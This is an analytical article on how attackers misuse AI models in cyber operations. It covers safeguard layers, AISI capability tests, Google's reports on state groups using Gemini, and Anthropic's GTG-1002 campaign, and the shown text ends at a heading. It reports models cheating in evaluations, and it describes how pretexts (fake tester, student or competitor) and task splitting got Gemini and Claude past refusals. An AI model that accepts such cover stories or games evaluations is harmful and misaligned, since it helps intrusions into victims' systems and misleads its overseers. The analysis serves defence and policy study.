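# Misuse of AI models in cyber operations and the circumvention of safeguards

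## Safeguards, circumvention and offensive cyber capability

Misuse of AI models in cyber operations is the use of large language models to break into computer systems without their owners' permission. The models behind assistants such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can answer questions, but they can also work as agents. A user gives an agent tools and a goal, and it acts over many steps with little human direction. Some of the people who misuse these models are criminals, and others belong to state-sponsored groups, which are hackers who investigators judge to be working for a government.

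Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, and users reach them through an account. Others are open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and alter the models. Developers try to prevent harmful use with safeguards, which range from model training to account bans. An attacker who gets help that a safeguard should have blocked has circumvented it, whatever the method.

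Attackers do not always have to circumvent safeguards. Much of what an intruder needs is ordinary technical help that a model will give to anyone, and some of the rest may be available from a model with weaker safeguards or none. How much the safeguards protect therefore depends on how often an attack requires something they block.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency with which hostile actors work, but not what they want.

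### Four layers of protection

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model bases its decision on the request, the conversation so far and any files the user has supplied, so it can take account of context that a list of forbidden words would miss. It cannot check whether the user is telling the truth, and it normally has no access to the same person's other conversations. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model or its classifiers allow what they would normally block, still sometimes succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI chose, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

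A classifier is a separate system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. The developer can tighten it without retraining the model, and it can stop an answer that the model should have refused to give. But it also works on text, so it does not block misuse when neither the request nor the answer looks harmful.

Monitoring an account over several weeks can reveal a purpose that no single request shows, for instance when the same organisation's systems keep appearing in conversations that are supposedly about different things. The developer can then ban or restrict the account. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber help to accounts that it assesses as higher risk, and it has widened the context that its monitoring covers. However, a ban usually comes after the account has already had some help, and the developer has no record of what the attacker does with a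 rival company's model or on a private machine.

Developers can limit access before anyone sends a request by deciding who may use a model at all, or who may use it with looser safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* contrasts Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, to a small group with OpenAI's release of the comparably capable GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as a framework based on identity and trust, to give verified defenders more help with security work than other users get. Such vetting can establish that an account belongs to a real company with a security team, but not who will be using the account six months later.

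### Ways round the layers

A pretext is a false account of who is asking or why, which the model cannot check. The most natural one is that the target's owner has hired the user to test its defences. Real testers ask for the same kind of help, so a model that refused all of them would be of little use to the security industry. The operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic labels GTG-1002 told Claude a story of this kind. A pretext may also get a request past a classifier that takes the surrounding conversation as input. It should work less well where the developer requires proof of identity before granting access.

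An attacker can split a task into steps that each look harmless, without lying about any of them. A safeguard that checks each request separately will allow every step. The obvious remedy is to monitor across conversations, and OpenAI lists better handling of context across conversations among its changes for Astra. An attacker can respond by spreading the steps over several accounts, or over several companies' models so that no single developer has the whole record.

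Jailbreaks attack safety training and classifiers directly. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prohibited requests, because an attacker needs to find one only once. The Decoder reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5. However, a jailbreak does not hide the pattern of use in an account's history.

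Bans and access limits both depend on identifying the user, so people can evade them with a stolen or false identity. A banned user can open a new account under another name. Someone who takes over a vetted defender's account gets its looser safeguards and, for a while, benefits from the defender's good reputation.

Most layers of safeguards don't apply to models with published weights. A person who downloads such a model and runs it at home has no account for the developer to monitor or ban, and is unlikely to install a classifier to block their own misuse. Only the safety training comes with the download, and further training can erode it. A more thorough approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI assessed this in October 2026 on open-weight protein models and found it effective, though not necessarily durable against further training. It is hard to see how a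 developer could do the same for hacking. AISI regards the cyber skills of recent models as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, and a developer can't filter out coding and still have a commercially viable model.

### The stages of an intrusion

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in, move around and take data. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by the American consultancy Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven stages, and most accounts of intrusions use similar ones.

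The attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out what systems the target runs, which of them face the internet, and who works there. The attacker then gains initial access and secures a foothold, a presence that will survive a restart or a change of password. Once inside the network, the attacker collects credentials (passwords and their equivalents), uses them or some further weakness to gain higher privileges on a machine, and moves from that machine to others. The last stage is the objective, which Booz Allen describes as typically control of the whole network, though a spy would more often want a particular set of files.

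Attackers usually get in by methods that predate language models. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports, citing the NCSC's annual review, that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote-access service.

Some stages of an attack are easier for a safeguard to recognise than others. A request to summarise what a company has published about its computer systems could come from a salesman. Questions about passwords and privileges inside a network look more suspicious, but administrators and hired security testers ask them every day.

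### One request, two uses

Suppose someone gives a model a website's login code and asks it to review the code for security flaws. The model replies that the code accepts one kind of input without checking it properly, and says where. That answer would help a developer fix their own code, but it would also help someone who had copied the code from a company and planned to break into its site. Safety training and classifiers work on the text of the request and reply, which is the same in both cases and doesn't show who owns the code or what the person will do with the answer.

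A dual-use request is one that an attacker and a defender could make in the same words. For AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers had models look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research cloud platform. A list of those mistakes would also have helped an intruder.

A developer who looks only at the request therefore can't deny such help to attackers without also denying it to defenders. In practice, developers try to set the limit somewhere between finding a flaw and using it, or they rely on evidence from outside the conversation, such as account histories and vetted access. The limit is hard to set precisely because a defender often needs to show that a flaw is real before anyone will pay to fix it.

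### What models can do

Circumventing safeguards would matter less if models were poor at hacking. AISI has tracked their hacking ability since 2023 with two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model must find and exploit a weakness in one target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it must carry out an attack across a whole simulated network, which requires planning and recovering from mistakes.

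No model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at these tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a later AISI comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

The better-known result is from The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with no credentials and must reach a protected database. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded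 only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody had given it access to the network.

AISI's May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and attributes the improvement to the version. The post also gives GPT-5.5 a score of 3 of 10. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both record its score in AISI's first report as 2 of 10. AISI gave no reason for the change. It may have run the test again or counted differently, but the difference is small enough to be chance. A model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt will score 2 out of 10 about 28% of the time and 3 out of 10 about 25% of the time.

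The same caution applies, less strongly, to the two versions of Mythos. If they were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least that far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

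AISI measures the pace of change using a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from a little under threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI left open whether they marked a new, faster trend.

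These estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its abilities. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and uses simple scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. Both choices keep results comparable over time but understate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve. Cheating could have the opposite effect, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Still, leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from software-engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit.

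On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten a range harder than the 32-step attack, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not observed on its earlier ranges.

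A configuration error in the test gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The simulated network had automated protection but nobody monitoring it, one important Windows defence was off, and there were no cloud services, which most real organisations now rely on. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, and that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

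AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is the most important condition of the test for judging the value of safeguards. The result therefore measures the capability that the safeguards are meant to restrict, and an attacker with an ordinary account would not get that capability just by asking. It does make effective safeguards more important. OpenAI reserves Critical, the top level of its risk scale, for models that can, among other things, carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule that level out.

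### Three questions for every case

A model's ability to hack and an attacker's success in fooling it do not together show that the attack needed the fooling. To find that out, one has to ask three things of each operation:

1. Would the safeguards have refused the help if the request had been plain?
2. Was equal help available without circumvention?
3. Did the help change the outcome?

An operation depends on circumvention only if the model would have refused to help without the attacker's cover story, the same help was not available elsewhere, and the help made a difference to the operation. If the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere, even a perfect safeguard would have sent them there.

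Whether a model would have refused an undisguised request depends on the model, the date and the user. Astra may decline a plain request that GPT-5.6 Sol would have answered, and it may decline that request from a suspicious account but grant it to a vetted one. The developer is best placed to know because it has the conversations and can rerun the request without the disguise. Outsiders mostly have to infer the answer from the attacker's use of a disguise, which is weak evidence because people also lie as a precaution.

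Equal help can come from a person, conventional hacking software or another model, and more models are becoming available. In July 2026 AISI compared leading open-weight models with commercial ones and found the open models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag depends on the kind of work. One open model matched a commercial model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only one from November 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Help that is available only by circumvention in one month may therefore be available from a free model several months later, so any judgment about whether an operation could have had equal help without circumvention has to specify a date. An open-weight model that helps as released plainly counts as equal help without circumvention. On a strict reading,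 a model that refuses until its user trains the refusals away does not count, though it weakens the effect of a commercial developer's safeguards just as badly.

Whether the help changed the outcome is a question about uplift, meaning what an attacker achieves with AI beyond what they would have achieved without it. This is probably the hardest of the three questions to answer, because nobody can observe the same attack without the model. AISI's December test measured what the models did alone, not how much they would help a human attacker. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* summarises the NCSC's account of the attacks in the autumn of 2026, which is that the weaknesses were not new and the tools gave attackers nothing beyond the reach of ordinary threat actors. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. That can still change the outcome. A group with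 the staff to attack five organisations may attack fifty with a model's help, and most of those fifty would otherwise have been left alone. Time saved for the attacker counts as a changed outcome only if it affects what happens to the victims.

Dependence is therefore a strict test, and a safeguard that fails it can still be worth having. If a state-sponsored group needed an extra week and a stolen account to get what it wanted, the safeguard made the group's work harder and gave the developer another chance to notice, even though there would be no dependence according to the three answers.

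## State hacking groups' everyday use of Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, has reported since January 2025 on how state-sponsored groups use Gemini. The groups mostly asked for research, translation, writing and help with code, and Google mentions a pretext in only a minority of cases. Most of the group names below are Google's labels. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", usually a government-backed group, and UNC marks a cluster of activity that Google has not yet classified.

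### The first disclosures

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly looked up public information, translated text, checked code for errors and done basic programming. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited help.

For Google's first report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) used human analysts and a language model to review how government-backed groups used the Gemini web application. The research covered 2024 and found groups from more than 20 countries, according to TechTarget. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) lists the main uses as reconnaissance, research on software flaws and writing. National Law Review's *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI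 for Malicious Purposes* (2025) adds that groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea attempted jailbreaks. Most of those attempts failed. Google Cloud's later *AI risk and resilience* describes the state groups of that period as "largely unsuccessful in bypassing safety guardrails".

"Largely" is hard to assess without the number of attempts. Knowing that 20 countries were involved doesn't help, since a country could be counted for one group that asked three questions or for a dozen groups that used Gemini every day. Google's next three reports, from November 2025 to May 2026, give no totals for accounts, refusals or successful jailbreaks.

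### November 2025: refusals and cover stories

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes groups from China, Iran and North Korea using Gemini at every stage of an operation. A safeguard would have had no reason to block much of this, since an invitation to a fake conference, for example, can read the same as an invitation to a real one. UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, asked about cryptocurrency concepts and had Gemini write, in Spanish, work-related excuses and requests to reschedule meetings. The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to write phishing messages (deceptive messages meant to get a victim to click or reply) that appeared to come from well-known think tanks. It also used Gemini to translate specialised articles and research Israeli defence.

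Some of the technical work was nearly as ordinary. The Chinese group APT41 asked for help with code for several tools, including one for controlling compromised computers remotely. Another group with suspected links to China asked how to use access tokens it held for cloud servers, then asked for help navigating cloud systems it didn't know well. APT42 tried to build a program that would turn plain-language questions into searches of sensitive personal data, for example to find the owner of a phone number or trace someone's travel. Google closed the accounts but does not report that Gemini refused any of these requests.

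Gemini did refuse requests from two other groups, and both responded with a pretext. A China-linked group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already compromised, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer on safety grounds. The group then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, where breaking in is allowed, and Gemini gave it information that could help it exploit the system. The group then used the same story to seek help with phishing, attacking particular software and building web shells, which are small programs that give an intruder control of a web server. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the questions would have been harmless from a real competitor.

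Gemini refused some requests from the Iranian group Temp.Zagros, better known as MuddyWater, when the group was researching custom malware. The group claimed to be a student with a final university project, or to be writing a paper or an article on cybersecurity. Google calls these pretexts plausible but does not say which worked. The group also asked Gemini to fix a script that still contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the group's campaign more widely. Changing a cover story takes almost no effort, so Google's monitoring probably hurt the group more than the refusals did.

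iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* lists Russia among four countries whose groups misused Gemini during 2025, but APT28, the Russian intrusion group in Google's November report, used a different model. Its malware, deployed against Ukraine, sent requests through the hosting platform Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model supplied commands for collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

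### February 2026: from requests to targets

Google Threat Intelligence Group's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers the last quarter of 2025 and gives more detail on what groups did with Gemini's answers. The Chinese group Temp.HEX used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on particular people, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations. Google did not see the group attack those people directly as a result, but the group soon included similar targets in Pakistan in its campaign. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as recruiters, looked up defence and cybersecurity companies, their technical jobs and what those jobs paid, which are searches a job seeker would also make.

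APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario likely to get a response. It also used Gemini to develop and debug tools. The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026) lists a program that collects data from Google Maps and a system for managing SIM cards among these tools. APT41 used Gemini for routine technical help, repeatedly pasting in the public instructions for open-source tools and asking for explanations.

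The clearest refusal in the report involved UNC795, a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini refused when the group tried to create things that Google's policies forbid, and Google does not report any pretext that got around the refusal. The group still relied on Gemini throughout its operations, apparently because the permitted help was useful. Google does not discuss whether the group got the forbidden help from another model, and may not know.

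APT31, also Chinese, claimed to be a security researcher trying out a new tool, which is the same pretext as posing as an authorised tester, or nearly the same. It had Gemini analyse the results of attack tests against specific American targets and plan further tests. The report says generally that the groups' coding work triggered Gemini's safety responses, but it doesn't say whether Gemini had refused APT31 before the group invented its story, so the story may have been unnecessary.

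Steve Miller, who leads Google's work on AI threats, told The Hacker News that the company sees many experiments of this kind and that "they are not always successful", which implies that some are. He added that Gemini is getting better at recognising them.

The same report describes a case of task splitting without a false story. An unidentified developer wrote malware that asks Gemini for short pieces of code while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought it unlikely that anyone would judge the request malicious without knowing where it came from. Google suspects a single person or small group with modest skills and has not connected the malware to any known group, so it isn't a state case. But a state-sponsored group could use the method just as easily, and a better refusal policy would not stop it unless Gemini also refused ordinary programmers.

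### May to November 2026: more automation

By May 2026 the requests had become more numerous and more specialised. That month's edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly catalogued software flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. Google judged that the resulting stock of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. The report mentions no refusal or pretext in connection with this work.

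Google reports that UNC2814 used a pretext, telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in a certain kind of software while it looked for flaws in routers and other devices. Google counts this as jailbreaking, which may be right, but many honest users also tell a model to answer as an expert in the hope of a better answer, and Google does not say that Gemini had refused the plain question. Another group, APT27 from China, used Gemini to speed up work on an application for managing a fleet of devices, which Google thinks was meant to hide where the group's attacks came from. Fleet management is a normal business need, and the purpose became apparent only from details of the code.

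The May report still lists research and troubleshooting as the most common use, as with other language model users. Google also found Chinese groups using or testing tools that create accounts automatically or pool many of them, which makes a ban much less disruptive.

In September Google reported that a China-linked espionage group had tried to use Gemini to design an automated framework for testing and exploring networks, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Another group asked several models for attack scripts, phishing messages and help with debugging. Mitchell also describes a Russian group, UNC5792, that experimented with AI models in bots that search Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities, though he doesn't name the models.

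The latest report, from November 2026, focuses on software in which several agents split the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

The list of tasks that Microsoft and OpenAI published in 2024 would still describe much of what these groups do. But some groups now use software to send the requests, and sometimes to carry out the next step, instead of doing both by hand. This makes the amount of help a group can get more important, and the monitoring of accounts more important too.

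### What "no direct attacks" means

Google Threat Intelligence Group stated in February 2026 that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state-sponsored groups it tracks. But the same report describes APT31 misrepresenting itself to Gemini, so at least one of these groups did try to get round the model's safeguards.

Google does not define a direct attack. The statement appears in a discussion of model theft, where Google contrasts breaking into a company to steal its secrets with copying a model by sending it large numbers of queries. Google saw private companies and researchers attempt the latter. The most natural reading is therefore that a direct attack targets the model itself, for example by stealing it or tampering with it. The statement does not cover a group that persuades Gemini to help attack someone else, because that group is using the model as a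 tool.

Even on this reading, the claim covers only what Google observed from the groups it tracks. A group skilled enough to steal a frontier model might also be skilled enough to go unnoticed. A company that queried Gemini on a government's behalf might not be among the tracked groups either, though Google offers no evidence that this happened. Google also cannot vouch for what happened inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

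The May 2026 report also claims that attackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models" and were instead targeting the software around the models, such as the libraries that connect a model to other programs. An appendix to the report lists expert personas as a way of steering models past safeguards, which seems to conflict with this claim if it is about jailbreaks. For both to be true, Google Threat Intelligence Group must mean more by "core security logic" than the refusals that a cover story can sometimes get past, but it does not explain what else the phrase covers.

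Attackers have continued to target the software around AI models. Hindustan Times reports that a suspected North Korean group changed the settings files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that starting the program also installed the group's malware. The attack harmed Claude Code's users and did not require manipulating the model.

### Services that sell "jailbroken" models

Hackers who don't want to work around Gemini's safeguards can look for a model advertised as having none. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which follows the English- and Russian-language forums where criminals sell such services, found in November 2025 that the market had matured. Sellers advertised tools for malware and research on software flaws, and almost every notable tool was advertised for phishing. Some sellers offered a free basic version with advertisements and charged a subscription for more features.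 Because this evidence comes from the sellers' own publicity, it is a better guide to customer demand than to how well the tools work.

The seller of one of the products, Xanthorox, described it as a custom-built AI, running on the seller's own machines, that could produce malware, ransomware and phishing messages by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox had no model of its own and used open-source tools to connect several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini. Google shut down all the accounts and projects it could link to the service. More generally, it concluded that criminals were struggling to build their own models and relied on established ones.

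It is less clear how much jailbreaking Xanthorox involved. The summary of Google's report calls the commercial models behind such services jailbroken, but the account of the investigation describes only the components and how they fitted together. The seller may have found a reliable way past Gemini's refusals, or customers may have been paying for answers Gemini would have given them anyway and for not dealing with Google directly. Customers of such a service reach the model through the service's own account, so the developer can't easily tell them apart.

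This finding is mildly encouraging about the value of safeguards. If the apparent alternative to Gemini is really Gemini, improving Gemini's safeguards also weakens the alternative, and closing the seller's accounts cuts off every customer at once. But Google examined only one service in detail, and sellers can open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model, which gets more attractive as those models improve. Google does not connect any state-sponsored group with Xanthorox, and such a group would seem to have little need of it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Chinese group UNC5673 had already assembled its own tools for pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts by May 2026.

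### Did the groups depend on getting past Gemini's safeguards?

The groups probably did not need a pretext for most of this work, since Google's reports suggest that they mostly asked for it plainly. The November 2025 and February 2026 reports describe thirteen cases of a state-sponsored group using Gemini to support hacking, counting a group twice if it appears in both. Google mentions a pretext in three of them, in which the users posed as a competitor, a student and a researcher. The competitor and student cases are the only ones where it describes a refusal that the pretext was meant to overcome.

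Only three of the thirteen cases involved a pretext, which shows that a state group could get a good deal of useful help without one. The count is not a reliable estimate of how often state groups use pretexts, because Google chose the cases. It had good reason to include the more interesting ones, which would make pretexts look more common than they are. But Google can describe only the groups it has identified, and it may never have noticed a group that used a convincing pretext from a clean account, which would make pretexts look less common.

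For routine tasks, the groups could have got equal help from search engines, translation software or rival assistants, and Temp.HEX and APT42 were already using other AI tools as well as Gemini. For coding work, Google Threat Intelligence Group compares what AI gives skilled attackers to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two long-established toolkits for breaking into systems. It is less clear whether the groups could have found equal help with the tasks that Gemini refused. Given the lag that AISI measured in open-weight models, a group that Gemini refused in autumn 2025 might have had to use a model about as good as the leading ones from early that year. That would have been enough for many purposes. An open-weight model was enough for the simple commands that APT28's malware needed, but this is little evidence of how well one would find weaknesses in an unfamiliar system.

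The evidence is weakest on whether Gemini's help changed the outcome of attacks. Google's reports describe requests and sometimes the campaigns that followed, but they identify no victim of a state-sponsored group who would have been safe if Gemini had refused. The closest link between a request and an attack involves UNC6418, which used Gemini to search for email addresses and account credentials, then sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google has not attributed UNC6418 to any government. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that no state-sponsored group had gained a breakthrough capability from AI. Gemini's help could still have changed outcomes, since a group that writes better phishing messages in more languages will presumably deceive more people.

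Google's strongest claim of uplift concerns APT45, which sent thousands of prompts. If Google is right that the group could not practically have built up the same stock of exploits by hand, AI helped it substantially. Google does not report any intrusion that used these exploits, or that the group had to deceive the model. A limit on volume or closer monitoring of the account might have stopped APT45 sooner than stricter refusals, which would also have hindered defenders checking whether known flaws affect their own systems.

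The group that posed as a competitor comes closest to depending on Gemini. Gemini refused its plain request but answered when the group used the pretext, and the answer was useful enough that the group kept using the pretext. But Google does not say whether the group could have got an equally good answer elsewhere, or whether the answer helped it get any further into the system. Google could probably settle part of the first question by putting the group's original request to the open-weight models of the time.

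## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic discovered in September 2025, used Claude Code, which can write and run programs, to do much of its hacking. Most of the state groups in Google's reports asked Gemini for help but did the hacking themselves. GTG-1002 got around Claude's refusals by using a pretext and splitting up tasks. Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and outside researchers soon disputed how much of it to believe.

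### What Anthropic found

According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of intrusions and says the group got into major technology companies and government agencies, but it does not name them. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic worked out its extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It published its findings in November.

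Anthropic attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave the reasons under oath at a December 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He cited technical evidence from the private network that the group used to hide its connections. He also said that the targets matched known Chinese ones, and that the operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gives a similar account in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He adds that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state groups', and that he could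 not disclose all the evidence.

Keeping office hours is weak evidence that the group was state-sponsored, since a contractor or a criminal in the same time zone might keep them too. The overlap with earlier groups would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details. The attribution matters little for judging how the safeguards performed, because a criminal gang could have told Claude the same story. It matters more for estimating what the group could have done without Claude, since a government can usually find other hackers.

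### The division of labour

The group built a scaffolding framework that ran many Claude agents at once. After an operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into technical jobs, assigned them to agents, tracked their progress and used each result to decide what to request next. It connected Claude to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. Nearly all of those tools were open-source programs that security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and the group's custom work went into integrating them.

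Claude first mapped a target's systems and looked for weaknesses. It wrote code to exploit them, checked that the code would work, and reported to an operator, who decided whether to attack. Once inside, Claude collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened. The operators decided whether to use those credentials to move further into the network. Claude then searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service, and an operator made the final choice of what to take. Claude kept written records throughout so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

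Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It contrasts this with a case it identified in June 2025, in which people directed the attack throughout. In a shorter post with the same title as the full report, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

It is unclear exactly what the 80 to 90% figure measures. The full report applies it to tactical work, the shorter post to the campaign, and Graham's written testimony to tasks. Anthropic bases the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It also gives times for two examples. Finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes, while extracting data from a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. If the operator's shortest times went with Claude's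 shortest, and the longest with the longest, the operator's share was only about 3 to 5% of the total time. The 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for the human share must therefore include other work or measure something other than time.

None of these figures appears to include the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part. CyberScoop also found at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checks Claude's output or sends it back for more work. Anthropic's claim that the attack ran largely without human intervention is therefore fair only if it refers to the hours after someone had launched the attack.

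Claude Code may still have saved a lot of labour. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people, and Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator did the work of a ten-person team.

### How the pretext and the splitting worked together

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators first had to get around its refusals. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. The shorter post gives a slightly different account, in which they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. Graham's written testimony says they used the pretext "in some instances", which suggests that they didn't always need it.

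The framework split the work into tasks. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate in isolation, and many were routine for administrators, such as checking whether a password works. The group also spread the tasks over many accounts, with separate copies of Claude working on different parts of the attacks on different targets. No single conversation, and probably no single account, showed the whole operation.

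The pretext and the splitting of tasks each made up for a weakness in the other. Some steps look suspicious however small they are, such as writing code to break into a particular organisation's server, and the pretext gave those steps an innocent explanation. Without the splitting, the same supposed tester would have attacked a bank, a chemical company and a government agency in one conversation, which would have made the pretext harder to believe.

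It is less clear why the testing pretext kept working until the end of an intrusion. Testers usually stop once they have shown that a database is exposed, whereas Claude downloaded data and ranked it by intelligence value. Perhaps the framework described that job in neutral terms, or perhaps Claude failed to notice that the job didn't fit the pretext. Anthropic also reports that Claude kept its working context across sessions lasting several days, which should have given it more chances to notice. Presumably the framework carried over the technical details but not the purpose. Better safety training could help a model notice such a mismatch, but it would help much less if the instructions left out whose data it was. Anthropic has not published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

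Anthropic calls the whole method jailbreaking, but the term fits the pretext better than the task splitting. The pretext got Claude to do things it would normally have refused, while Claude would normally have agreed to many of the smaller jobs.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that asking a model to find vulnerabilities should trigger an instant flag. That flag would have caught GTG-1002 along with every honest security tester, so Anthropic could have used it only to choose accounts for closer review.

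### Why monitoring caught what refusals missed

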